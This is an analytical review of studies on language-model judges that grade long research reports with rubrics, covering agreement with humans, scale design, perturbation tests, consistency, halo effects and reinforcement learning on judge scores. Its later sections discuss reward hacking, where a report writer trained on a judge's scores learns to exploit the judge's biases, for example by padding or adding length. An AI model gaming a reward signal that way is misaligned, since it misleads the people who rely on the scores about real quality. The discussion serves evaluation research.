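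*ResearchRubrics* tested whether adding detail to checklist items brings a judge closer to human graders on long reports. Adding short examples to the items, such as the name of a relevant policy, raised agreement by 0.01 to 0.03 in macro-F1. When a language model expanded and rephrased the items, agreement fell by about 0.2, to between 0.51 and 0.56, which is close to chance. Extra words alone are unlikely to cause such a large drop, so the rewritten items probably required something different from the originals. A judge could then apply them correctly and still disagree with the human graders. Anyone who uses a model to polish a rubric should check that each item still means the same thing.

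### Two grades or three

In *ResearchRubrics*, macro-F1 between human graders and judge models was 0.53–0.57 with three grades and rose to 0.72–0.76 when the researchers merged "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied". They concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell reports apart.

The higher figures don't justify this conclusion, because merging two grades raises macro-F1 even if the judge is no more accurate. Suppose a human and a judge grade 100 items as follows.

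| | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partial | Judge: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: satisfied | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| Human: partial | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Human: not satisfied | 3 | 7 | 15 |

F1 is 0.80 for "satisfied", 0.40 for "partial" and 0.60 for "not satisfied", so macro-F1 is 0.60. Merging the last two grades turns the 15 disagreements between "partial" and "not satisfied" into agreements. F1 is then 0.80 for both remaining grades, so macro-F1 rises by 0.20 to 0.80. The rise is about as large as in the real data, even though the judge's verdicts haven't changed. Random guessing also scores higher with fewer grades. If the grades are equally common, it gets a macro-F1 of about 0.33 with three grades and 0.50 with two.

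Partial credit records differences that are lost with only two grades. Suppose an item requires a report on a medical treatment to explain the side effects. One report names them without saying how common or serious they are, and another leaves them out. Both fail with two grades, but partial credit separates them, and this is often the difference that matters for depth. Partial credit also adds a boundary that graders may draw in different places, which is a good reason to prefer two grades when each item is a single fact, as *DRBench Pro* does.

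A fairer test would calculate each report's total score with and without partial credit and check which total better predicts experts' ratings of the whole report. In *ResearchRubrics*, the three systems ranked in the same order either way. Google's scored 67.7% with partial credit and 61.5% without, OpenAI's 66.4% and 59.7%, and Perplexity's 56.6% and 48.7%.

### The length, order and labels of the scale

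*DEER* also tested different scales with the same items and guidance. Its standard scale has ten points, with descriptions for five bands of two points each.

| Scale | Pearson correlation with experts | Spearman correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Ten points, five described bands | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Five points, with descriptions | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Ten points, no descriptions | 0.72 | 0.63 |

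The standard version did best, but these are the same 45 reports, and the differences are small enough to be chance. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scores from people and models on three scales, and found the closest agreement on a scale of 0 to 5 and the weakest on 0 to 10. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because that study measured agreement on the scores themselves, which suffers if people and models use a long scale differently. The correlations in the table aren't affected by such differences, and the experts used a five-point scale throughout. A longer scale might therefore be better for ranking reports, and a shorter one for deciding which reports deserve at least a 4.

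The order of the levels can also affect scores. A judge choosing among five level descriptions is doing something like a multiple-choice test, and it may favor a level because of its place in the list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested this by rearranging the levels so that each score appeared equally often in each position. The six judges had position biases, which differed by model. The order of the criteria also affected scores when a prompt contained several, which is another reason to grade focus and depth in separate calls.

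*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) changed the order of the levels, the labels for the scores, and the score attached to a reference answer. Changing the order or the labels had some effect but left the overall distribution of scores much the same, except with the small model Qwen3-8B. A similar distribution doesn't guarantee similar scores for individual reports, because some can rise while others fall. Changing the score attached to the reference answer had a large effect. This matters for prompts like Prometheus's, which present the reference answer as an example of a 5.

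Judges may also give certain numbers more often than others, regardless of the text. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), an audit of whether the direction of a scale biases judges, describes how Asato and colleagues estimate this tendency by asking a model for random numbers, then use the estimate to adjust its scores. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), Weng and colleagues found that judges that check AI behavior for safety gave different verdicts on the same behavior after minor edits to the rubric.

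None of these experiments graded long reports for focus or depth. Still, a simple precaution is to regrade a sample of reports with the levels in reverse order. If the scores change, averaging the scores from the two orders should remove part of the bias.

### Damaging one passage

When researchers add a fault to a report, they know which version should score higher without relying on anyone's taste. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, had a language model rewrite one passage of a report to introduce a single fault. Two people checked that the fault appeared only in the new version and that the rewrite had introduced no other serious faults. The judge scored each version separately and was counted as correct if it gave the original a higher score.

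Of the 200 pairs, 30 have a passage that drifts off topic or includes irrelevant material, so they test focus directly. Another 28 have incomplete coverage, meaning that the report omits important aspects or treats them too briefly. Because this group includes both omissions and brief treatment, it can't show whether a judge recognizes shallow treatment in particular.

Judges did poorly on these 58 pairs when they read whole reports with a rubric. The best, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, was correct on 43%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct on 41%, GPT-5.4 on 40% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 29%. A tie counted as an error, so the judges may often have given both versions the same score rather than preferred the damaged report. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

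The researchers also compared judging with and without a rubric, and judging whole reports with judging single passages. The 200 pairs covered seven kinds of fault, and the table shows the share of pairs that each judge got right.

| Judge | Whole report, no rubric | Whole report, rubric | Passage, no rubric | Passage, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 14.5% | 25.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5% | 39.5% | 37.6% | 45.5% |
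| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5% | 32.5% | 23.2% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.0% | 38.0% | 34.8% | 55.3% |

The rubric helped every judge, but part of the gain may come from fewer ties. With a rubric, the researchers averaged several scores instead of using one overall score, so a one-point change on any of them could separate the two versions. Even breaking ties at random would raise the figures, because a judge that gave every report a random decimal score would be correct half the time. The 57% for Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often it scored the damaged version higher.

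Passages were easier to judge than whole reports, partly because the fault made up more of the text. In practice, nobody knows in advance which passage has the fault, and a judge that grades every passage may also find faults in good ones. The advantage depended on the type of fault. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro detected incomplete coverage better in single passages, but detected drift from the topic better in whole reports. The result for drift supports the earlier case for grading focus on the whole report.

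### Removing analysis and adding padding

Wang and colleagues made larger changes to 30 reports in their *RubricAtlas* experiment. First they deleted every passage that answered one of the checklist's analytical questions. The average score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 out of 1 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the judge, and from 0.57 to 0.19 with GPT-6-luna, an OpenAI model. Scores for questions that didn't rely on any deleted passage changed by about 0.03, roughly as much as when the judges regraded an unchanged report. The scores therefore fell because analysis was missing and not just because the report was shorter.

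This is good evidence that a detailed checklist can detect missing analysis, but weaker evidence about depth, because the researchers removed the whole answer to a question. A harder test would leave the answer in place but remove its reasoning. The revisions by Wu and colleagues came closer to this, and their judges had much more trouble.

The researchers also made reports 40% longer, either with irrelevant text from another kind of financial report or by repeating paragraphs. Neither change had a detectable effect on the total score. The estimated effects ranged from 0 to 1.1 points out of 100. The experiment was large enough to rule out only effects of more than about 3 points, but that is enough to show that the judges didn't give much credit for padding.

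For focus, the same result is a failure. A reader should notice at once that a report has 40% irrelevant text added, and a focus score should fall sharply. The checklist lists what a report should contain, so its score didn't fall, and a writer graded only on such a checklist would have no reason to cut anything.

The irrelevant text was also an easy case because it was about another subject. Writers who pad a report usually restate their points, add general background and describe things that need no description. Wang and colleagues didn't test this kind of padding, which is probably more likely to fool a judge because it is all on topic.

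### Whether longer reports score higher

Longer reports often score higher, but not always. In *ResearchRubrics*, the correlation between length and score was about 0.24 to 0.28 for Google's and OpenAI's systems. In *RubricAtlas*, a report twice as long as another on the same task scored about 6 points higher with one judge and 4 points higher with the other, after adjusting for which system wrote each report. *DEER* found almost no relationship between length and score across 800 reports (Pearson −0.02, Spearman 0.10). Within individual tasks, 36 of the 50 Pearson correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2.

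A positive correlation between length and score doesn't prove that judges reward length, because a longer report has more room for the content that a checklist requires. Judges could also reward length when the correlation is near zero, if the systems that write the longest reports write less coherently and lose as many points for it. *ResearchRubrics* therefore calls for experiments that change the length while holding the information constant. The padding experiment in *RubricAtlas* does roughly this. It suggests that most of the advantage of longer reports comes from their content, but it can't exclude a small reward for length itself.

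### A test that would isolate focus and depth

None of these experiments shows that a judge can lower its depth score for a shallow report without also changing its focus and coverage scores. To test this, researchers could make several versions of each report, have the judge score every version on all three criteria, and compare the changes in scores with the changes they expected.

| Change to the report | Focus | Depth | Coverage |
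|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an off-topic passage | Falls | Same | Same |
| Replace explanations with equally long descriptions of the same topics | Same | Falls | Same |
| Delete one main topic | Same | Same | Falls |
| Restate existing points at greater length | Same | Same | Same |
| Change only the headings and formatting | Same | Same | Same |

In the heat pump report, the second change would replace the explanation of why output falls in cold weather with a list of different models' outputs. The report would still be about heat pumps in the cold and would be just as long, but readers would no longer learn why output falls. If the judge lowered all three scores, they would all be measuring general quality.

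Other researchers have built parts of such a test. *Super Research* (2026) includes a prompt for a "malicious editor" that removes one to three facts while keeping the report readable. *BabelJudge* (2026) adds repeated sentences to check whether a judge rewards length. The *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) reformats text, paraphrases it and changes its length, none of which should affect the score.

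People would need to confirm each change, preferably by rating the reports on all three criteria without knowing which version they were reading. The judge should also grade the unchanged reports twice. When Wang and colleagues did this, one judge's scores fell by an average of 2.5 points the second time. Without the repeat grading, they could have mistaken a drop like this for an effect of padding.

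The test wouldn't have to be very large. If the change in score has a standard deviation of one point across reports, about 32 reports would give an 80% chance of detecting an average drop of half a point. Detecting an average drop of a quarter of a point with the same probability would take about 126. The test could also use digressions of one, three and ten paragraphs to check whether the focus score reflects their length as well as their number.

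## How far judge models agree with one another and with themselves

If a judge regrades an unchanged report and the score changes, the change must come from the judge. Researchers can measure such changes without human ratings by running the same prompt again, and comparing two judge models is almost as easy. Neither comparison shows that a score is right. If a judge gives a report a 2 for depth in one run and a 4 in the next, at least one of those scores is wrong, but a judge that gives it a 4 every time may be repeating the same mistake.

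### One judge, several runs

*OmniThink* (Xi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares a report-writing system of that name with STORM, Co-STORM and two simpler systems. The judge, Prometheus 2, scored articles on 100 topics for relevance, breadth, depth and novelty. The researchers ran the judge three times and published one variance for each system and criterion. They describe the variances, which range from 0.0011 to 0.0132, as relatively small.

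These figures almost certainly describe the average score over all 100 articles. Prometheus 2 gives whole-number scores, so an article that gets 4, 4 and 5 in three runs has a variance of at least 0.22. If that happened to one article and the other 99 scores never changed, the mean variance per article would be at least 0.0022, which is twice the smallest published figure.

An average of 100 scores can be stable even if the individual scores aren't. If the scores change independently, the variance of a single article's score is 100 times the variance of the average. The table applies this calculation to the mean of the five systems' variances.

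| Criterion | Variance of the average | Implied standard deviation for one article |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.0028 | 0.53 |
| Breadth | 0.0055 | 0.74 |
| Depth | 0.0060 | 0.78 |
| Novelty | 0.0098 | 0.99 |

A depth score for one article would therefore typically change by about three quarters of a point from run to run, on a scale where one point separates "good" from "excellent". Three runs give only a rough estimate, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.4 points.

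Even the averages are too unstable for close comparisons. When GPT-4o wrote the articles, OmniThink averaged 4.66 for depth and Co-STORM 4.65, but either average could easily change by 0.06 in another run. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, repeated each judgment ten times. The averages separated strong systems from weak ones, but the uncertainty was about as large as the gap between systems ranked next to each other.

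Newer judges can be much more consistent. *ViDR* (2026), a paper on research reports that include images, reports a test in which one judge scored each report three times. For 99% of the reports, the three overall scores were within half a point of each other, and the mean standard deviation was 0.07. That deviation is about a tenth of the variation estimated for Prometheus 2, though an overall score may be more consistent than a score for depth alone.

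The judge's temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, also affects how consistently it scores. Prometheus 2 ran at its default temperature of 1.0. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam three times each at a temperature of 0.7. In a smaller test, lowering the temperature to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the model. A temperature of zero makes scores easier to reproduce but doesn't make them more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that three open models were slightly less accurate at detecting false statements in summaries when they always chose the most likely answer.

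Some criteria are harder to score consistently than others. *FinResearchBench II*, a benchmark of financial reports, had a judge answer the same prompt of about a hundred yes-or-no requirements three times, and reported the share of verdicts that changed at least once.

| Quality | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 6.9% |
| Comprehensiveness | 8.6% |
| Readability | 9.4% |
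| Insight | 10.0% |

Instruction-following is the closest of these to focus, and insight is the closest to depth. So the judge was more consistent about focus than depth in both this experiment and *OmniThink*, although the difference in *OmniThink* could be due to chance. If changes of this size were independent, they would move a report's total by only about 1.5 percentage points, because each question has about 139 requirements.

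Small changes in score between runs matter more when someone uses the scores to choose the best of several drafts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) reports a test of eight versions of each of 39 tables that software had read from images. A judge scored every version three times and gave the same score each time in 69% of cases. But the top-scoring versions were the same in all three runs for only 41% of the tables. Competing drafts are often so close in quality that a small random change in score can reorder them.

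A judge can also change when its developer updates it. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the scores shifted every time. Going from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points out of 1,000, so a school that switched models would have seen scores drop sharply even though the writing hadn't changed. Regrading the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have detected four of the five shifts.

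High consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) tested two small judges on short answers. The judges gave the same score all three times for 97% and 92% of the answers, but their scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.28 and 0.34. Disagreement among the human raters doesn't explain this, since their ratings correlated with one another at 0.97. Xi and colleagues found something similar for novelty. Their judge scored OmniThink 11% higher than Co-STORM, a gap far too large to be explained by random variation between runs, but 15 volunteers who compared articles on 20 topics saw only a marginal difference.

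### Different judges

In Sunkavalli's experiment, the 12 judges' scores correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but the most lenient judge's average was 219 points higher than the harshest judge's. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) also found that when ten models judged whether answers were correct, changing the model rarely affected accuracy but shifted leniency by up to 56 percentage points. A minimum score for depth therefore means little unless the judge model is specified.

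The two judges in *Autorubric* also differed in leniency. They gave the same verdict on 78.5% of the checklist items (kappa 0.53), and in three quarters of the disagreements Gemini 3 Flash accepted an item that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected. Both ranked the three deep research systems in the same order overall, but they agreed on the full order for only 15 of the 65 individual questions, compared with about 11 expected from random guessing.

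*Autorubric* classified items by keyword and found that the judges disagreed on 14% of those about depth and 28% of those about critical analysis. The lower figure doesn't show that depth is easy to judge, because only 84 verdicts fell into the depth group and the critical analysis items require evaluating strengths and limitations, which many people would count as part of depth.

The judges agreed least about the strongest system, with a kappa of 0.40, compared with 0.50 for the middle system and 0.65 for the weakest. About two fifths of the gap in kappa between the strongest and weakest systems comes from how kappa corrects for chance. When a system passes most items, two judges are more likely to agree by chance, so the same rate of matching verdicts gives a lower kappa. The rest of the gap comes from more frequent disagreement, as the judges' verdicts matched on 75% of items for the strongest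 system and 83% for the weakest.

*Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) describes a similar pattern among four judges that scored several models on processing financial documents. All four judges ranked the same model last, but they chose three different models for first place, and GPT-5.5 ranked itself first. Their scores for individual qualities correlated at only 0.43 to 0.54.

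### What a unanimous panel predicts

Disagreement between judges can be a useful warning. *FinResearchBench II* compared a panel of three models with three financial analysts, and the table shows how often each group was unanimous.

| | Analysts unanimous | Analysts split |
|---|---|---|
| Models unanimous | 2,867 | 569 |
| Models split | 245 | 371 |

When the models and the three analysts were each unanimous, the two groups gave the same verdict 98.7% of the time. This figure leaves out the items on which the analysts disagreed among themselves. Of all the items on which the models were unanimous, all three analysts agreed with them on 82%, the analysts were split on 17%, and all three disagreed with them on 1%. The models were therefore sometimes unanimous on questions that experts would debate.

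The researchers then kept a requirement for the benchmark only if the three models agreed on it for all ten reports on a question, which eliminated 74% of the 14,450 candidates. The resulting ranking of ten systems hardly changed when they removed any one model from the panel and repeated the selection (Spearman 0.99). But this kind of filter may remove more requirements about insight than about simple facts, since verdicts on insight were the least stable. The benchmark would then be more reliable partly because it measured less depth.

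### Agreement on models and on single texts

In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) measured agreement at several levels in one experiment. They had 32 language models complete 100 writing tasks, ranging from Gothic fiction to patent documents. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored every text from 1 to 10 on criteria written for its task, and repeated this at 11 temperature settings, for 105,600 evaluations in total. The tasks were general writing, so the results apply only indirectly to research reports.

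| What the researchers compared | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of the 32 models | Spearman correlation | 0.99 |
| Scores for single texts | Pearson correlation | 0.72 |
| Scores for single texts, with leniency counted as error | ICC(2,1) | 0.67 |

The near-perfect ranking was easier to achieve because the models were so different. Their average scores ranged from 1.2 to 7.8, and eight had never been trained to follow instructions. Ranking three good deep research systems is much harder.

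As in *Autorubric*, judges agreed less about better writers. Correlations between judges were above 0.85 for several weak models but only 0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest scores. Song and colleagues argue that judges rely on surface features such as formatting, fluency and a confident tone, and that these features are enough to identify bad writing but not to tell good texts apart.

At least part of this pattern has a simpler explanation. The correlation between judges depends on how much the texts differ in quality as well as on how accurate the judges are. Suppose each judge's scores have an error variance of 1. Two judges will correlate at 0.75 if the true quality of the texts has a variance of 3, and at 0.50 if it has a variance of 1, even though the judges are equally accurate in both cases. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) criticizes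 an earlier paper for treating a low reliability figure as a sign of an incapable judge without considering this effect.

The results for one of the 32 models support the simpler explanation. Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training had both the lowest average score, 1.2, and the lowest agreement, 0.60. Its texts were far too poor for polish to mislead the judges, but an average so close to the bottom of the scale leaves very little variation in scores for them to agree about. The same could happen near the top if good models wrote texts of similar quality. Under either explanation, a user comparing reports from strong systems should expect less agreement than the overall figures suggest.

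### Shared rubrics and shared habits

Song and colleagues also tested whether the judges agreed because of the rubric. For texts by two of the models, they had each judge recall knowledge about the task, consider its own likely biases, write a rubric with five criteria, and then score the text. They compared this with versions in which the judges shared more of the rubric. The table shows the correlations between judges.

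| What the judges shared | DeepSeek-R1's texts | Qwen3-235B's texts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Names of five criteria | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| A full rubric by Claude (Gemini and GPT only) | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| One fixed rubric for every run | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The shared names were very general: content, style, structure, language and creativity. With them, agreement averaged over the two models rose from 0.24 to 0.62. The paper's headline figure of 62% for the share of agreement due to rubric structure is this gain of 0.38 divided by 0.62, and it is close to the correlation of 0.62 only by coincidence. Elsewhere, the paper gives correlations of 0.43 and 0.53 for the knowledge-based method on the same two models, so the size of the original drop is uncertain.

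Song and colleagues conclude that ordinary agreement among judges is largely an illusion, because judges reward the same surface features and stop agreeing once they have to think about substance. Their best example is a pitch for a tutoring company in China. With the ordinary rubric, the judges all overlooked China's 2021 ban on that kind of business, gave the pitch more than 9 out of 10 and praised its presentation. After the judges recalled what they knew about the field, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT's to 3.7, while Gemini still gave 9.9.

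Judges with different rubrics may disagree because they are measuring different things. A report on heat pumps could get a 9 from a judge whose rubric is mostly about engineering and a 5 from one whose rubric is mostly about costs, even if both judges are careful and accurate.

The version with Claude's rubric helps separate these explanations. Claude wrote the rubric after the same preparation, so it still drew on knowledge of the field. If that knowledge had exposed a false consensus, Gemini and GPT should have kept disagreeing when they used Claude's rubric. But their correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.61 for DeepSeek-R1's texts and from 0.19 to 0.65 for Qwen's, which suggests that most of the original drop came from differences between the rubrics. The evidence isn't entirely one-sided, because the same two judges agreed less with each other when they used the fixed rubric, at 0.42 and 0.31.

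The researchers also point out that the knowledge-based method increased agreement on educational and academic tasks but slightly reduced it on literature. They argue that random noise would have reduced it everywhere. That is a good argument against noise, but the result also fits the other explanation, since judges will write similar rubrics in fields with established standards. Without human ratings, the experiment can't show which method scored more accurately.

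Judges can agree almost completely when the rubric specifies what a good answer contains. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), the rubric for grading exams included the official answer, and the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the rubric, the judges agreed less. In Sunkavalli's essays, which have no official answer, differences in leniency between judges accounted for 17% of the variation, and their differing opinions of particular essays for another 14%. Research reports are more like these essays than the exams, though expert guidance can improve agreement, as it did in *DEER*.

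### Whether the criteria get separate scores

A judge might give the heat pump report a high score for coverage because its ten pages on efficiency are excellent. This is a halo effect, in which an overall impression affects the score on every criterion. Psychologists have documented it in human raters since Thorndike's work in 1920. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites that work as a reason to have judge models score one criterion at a time.

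The usual test is to correlate the scores for different criteria. Across the 20 combinations of report-writing system and language model in *OmniThink*, the average scores for relevance and depth correlate at 0.97, depth and breadth at 0.94, and relevance and breadth at 0.93. A combination's score for relevance, or focus, therefore closely predicts its score for depth. Co-STORM's evaluation fits this pattern, since every criterion ranked the systems in the same order.

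GPT-4o's articles may really have been both more focused and deeper than those of Qwen-Plus, a weaker model, so high correlations don't prove a halo effect. The judge could also tell the criteria apart when the difference was large enough, giving the articles GPT-4o wrote with a simple outline-based system 3.63 for breadth but only 2.38 for relevance and 2.56 for depth.

A moderate correlation between focus and depth scores doesn't rule out a halo effect, because random error lowers correlations. Suppose two runs of the judge correlate at 0.7 for focus and at 0.7 for depth. If the random errors in the two scores are independent, the expected correlation between focus and depth is at most 0.7, even if both scores measure only general quality. A correlation of 0.65 would then be close to the maximum. Researchers who report correlations between criteria should therefore also report how well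 each criterion's scores correlate between runs.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, examined Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark that uses a judge model to compare chatbot answers. They found correlations above 0.93 between scores on most of the criteria, so each score added little information to the others. They also tested how well the judges' scores on the criteria explained their overall verdicts. For one judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the scores left more than 90% of the variation in verdicts unexplained, so it would have been misleading to read them as the reasons for its verdicts.

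Deliberately damaging a text shows more clearly than correlations whether judge models confuse criteria. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) sorted the criteria from earlier studies into 11 qualities and designed 18 kinds of damage, each aimed at particular qualities. People checked the effects of the damage. The judge models confused the criteria even though the researchers had first removed vague and inconsistent definitions. Clearer wording alone may therefore not prevent the confusion, although newer models might do better.

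Sunkavalli tested for a halo effect with a method that doesn't require damaged texts. The official rubric for the Brazilian essays has five criteria. A statistical model estimated each essay's quality and each judge's severity, and Sunkavalli then checked whether the remaining errors on different criteria rose and fell together. Such a correlation suggests a halo effect because the model has already accounted for good essays scoring well on everything. When six inexpensive judges scored all five criteria in one call, the median correlation was 0.31. With a separate call for each criterion, the median was 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges.

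Human graders also show the effect. On two sets of American school essays, the median correlations were 0.19 and 0.37 for the judge models, and 0.36 to 0.47 and 0.53 to 0.59 for trained human graders. An earlier comparison suggested that judge models were worse than people, but it used different essays and criteria for the two groups. Sunkavalli considers the question open.

When one prompt contains a long checklist, a judge's verdict on one item can change depending on which other items are in the prompt, as *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes. The consistency test in *FinResearchBench II* would have missed this because it repeated the same prompt with the same list. Shuffling the items or splitting them between prompts would be a better test.

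### What averaging can repair

A judge's error can be divided into four parts: a bias that all the judges share, the judge's general leniency, an error specific to that judge on that report, and random variation between runs. Averaging several runs of one judge reduces only the random variation. Averaging different judges also reduces the errors specific to individual judges, but neither method reduces the shared bias.

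The table shows how far a score would typically be from the average of a very large panel of similar judges, calculated from Sunkavalli's estimates for the Brazilian essays.

| Scores averaged | Typical distance, in points out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One judge, one run | 98 |
| One judge, three runs | 92 |
| One judge, ten runs | 89 |
| Three judges, one run each | 57 |
| Ten judges, one run each | 31 |

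If judges are similarly priced, running three of them once each costs about as much as running one three times, and is far more useful here. Repeated runs would help more with a judge as variable as Prometheus 2 appears to have been. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's experiment on false statements in summaries, the majority verdict of three runs was 1 to 3 percentage points more accurate than a single run.

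A panel of judge models can be less accurate than its best member. *Autorubric* combined three models by majority vote to grade chatbot conversations. The panel matched the reference labels 57% of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash alone matched them 60% of the time. Another member, Llama 3.1 8B, was right only 19% of the time, so its votes lowered the panel's accuracy.

Panels also help less when their members make the same mistakes. If the errors of equally accurate judges correlate at 0.5, a panel of three reduces error variance only as much as one and a half independent judges would, and even an unlimited number would do no better than two. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats this correlation as a measure of reliability in its own right. Researchers can't estimate it from agreement between judges, since the judges may all be right or all be wrong. They need human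 ratings or known answers to tell the difference.

In Sunkavalli's study, 11 of the 12 judges were harsher than the human graders, so even the average of all 12 was about 88 points too low. Using 10 human-graded essays to adjust each judge's scores reduced its typical error from 191 points to 167, and using 100 reduced it to 160. Most of the error remained because the judges and the human graders disagreed about individual essays. This kind of adjustment would not have helped with the tutoring pitch, because the judges' mistake was specific to that text. Averaging their scores would still have given it more than 9 out of 10.

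## What happens when report writers are trained on rubric scores

A judge's mistakes do more damage when developers use its scores to train the model that writes the reports. The usual method is reinforcement learning. The writer produces several reports on the same question, the judge scores them, and training makes the writer more likely to produce reports like the high-scoring ones. A common version called GRPO subtracts the average score for that question from each report's score and divides the result by the standard deviation. If four reports score 4, 4, 4 and 5, the last gets a signal of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58.

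Subtracting the average score from each report's score removes the judge's general leniency, because adding a point to every score leaves the differences unchanged. The training signal then depends on differences between individual reports by the same writer, and Song and colleagues found that judges agree much less about individual texts than about rankings of models. Dividing by the standard deviation also inflates small differences. Scores of 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 give the same signals as 4, 4, 4 and 5, even if the extra tenth is noise.

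Random errors in a judge's scores slow learning but mostly cancel out over thousands of reports, while consistent errors add up. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias. A slight preference for long reports may do no harm when a judge ranks systems whose reports are about equally long, but a writer trained on that judge's scores can keep adding length while its score keeps rising.

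### How AgentCPM-Report learned to write

*AgentCPM-Report* describes an 8B model trained in three stages. The model starts with a short outline, drafts its sections, and then repeatedly chooses whether to expand a section into subsections or stop.

In the first stage, the model imitated about 33,000 steps, such as searches, outlines and passages, from reports by the much larger Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-235B was bad at deciding when to stop, so the researchers made it expand each report 12 times, had a judge score the drafts, and discarded everything after the highest-scoring one. The judge's scores therefore influenced the training even before reinforcement learning began. If the judge favored longer drafts, the examples would have stopped too late.

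In the second stage, the model received separate rewards for outlines, searches, passages and stopping decisions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct listed the errors in each passage and scored the passage from 1 to 5 for relevance, coverage, depth and novelty on Co-STORM's scales. Simple rules limited each passage's length, allowed at most 12 citations and required consistent language. Other rewards depended on whether the cited sources supported the claims and whether the citations matched those in a reference version. A single invented citation reduced the citation reward to zero.

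These checks make it harder to raise a depth score with endless detail or made-up facts. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that rewards for supporting claims and for covering key points are both necessary. When they strictly rewarded supported claims, answers covered less, and when they rewarded only coverage, more claims lacked support. Combining rewards for support, coverage and relevance gave the best balance.

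In the third stage, the model wrote four complete reports on each of 500 questions. Qwen3-32B scored them without reference answers for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, using criteria generated as in DeepResearch Bench. Du and colleagues had found that judges give almost every report a high score when they have no other report to compare it with. The four reports would then get similar scores, which would leave the model little to learn from.

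### A depth score for one passage

Co-STORM's depth scale mostly measures how many aspects of a topic a text explores, so what a score means for a single passage depends on the topic given in the judge's prompt. If that topic is the passage's own heading, such as "why heat pumps lose output in cold weather", the scale makes sense, and a 5 requires a full explanation of that topic alone.

If the topic is the user's whole question, the same passage deserves a low score because it ignores insulation, noise and cost. The easiest way to raise the score is to add a sentence about each, which makes the passage shallower. If every section does this, the report becomes repetitive, and a judge that sees only one passage at a time can't detect the repetition. Co-STORM's novelty scale adds to the problem by rewarding material beyond the user's original intent.

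The harm may be smaller than the wording suggests, because the model writes eight versions of each passage and learns from the differences between their scores. Suppose seven versions get a 2 and the one with the best explanation gets a 3. The model learns to explain, even though all the scores are too low. The danger is that the 3 goes instead to the version that mentions the most topics. A scale written for passages could avoid this by basing the score on whether the passage explains and supports its point, and leaving missing topics to the whole-report stage.

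### Gains after each stage

The table shows scores on DeepResearch Bench, where 50 means as good as the reference report, and the average number of headed sections and subsections per report.

| After stage | Comprehensiveness | Insight | Instruction-following | Readability | Headed sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imitation | 46.24 | 48.10 | 47.61 | 41.79 | 21 |
| 2. Rewards for single steps | 48.70 | 51.36 | 48.64 | 42.25 | 37 |
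| 3. Rewards for whole reports | 50.54 | 52.64 | 48.87 | 44.17 | 40 |

Insight, the quality closest to depth, rose by 4.5 points, mostly in the second stage. Instruction-following, the quality closest to focus, rose by only 1.3 points.

The number of sections nearly doubled, so the reports almost certainly became much longer. In a separate experiment, the researchers forced the finished model to expand its reports a fixed number of times, from 0 to 15. Scores for comprehensiveness and insight rose by nearly 6 points and leveled off at about nine expansions. Extra subsections can add real analysis, but a judge that favors longer reports would produce a similar curve.

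Judge models produced all these scores. DeepResearch Bench is also a fairly easy test for this system, because the third stage used the same kind of criteria. DeepConsult is a more independent test, in which o3-mini compared reports on 102 business questions with reports from OpenAI's system. The average score rose from 6.04 to 6.60, almost entirely in the third stage. The win rate rose from 54% to 58%, which could easily be chance. The gains therefore extend to a judge the model hadn't trained on, but human readers haven't confirmed them.

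### Rubrics learned from human preferences

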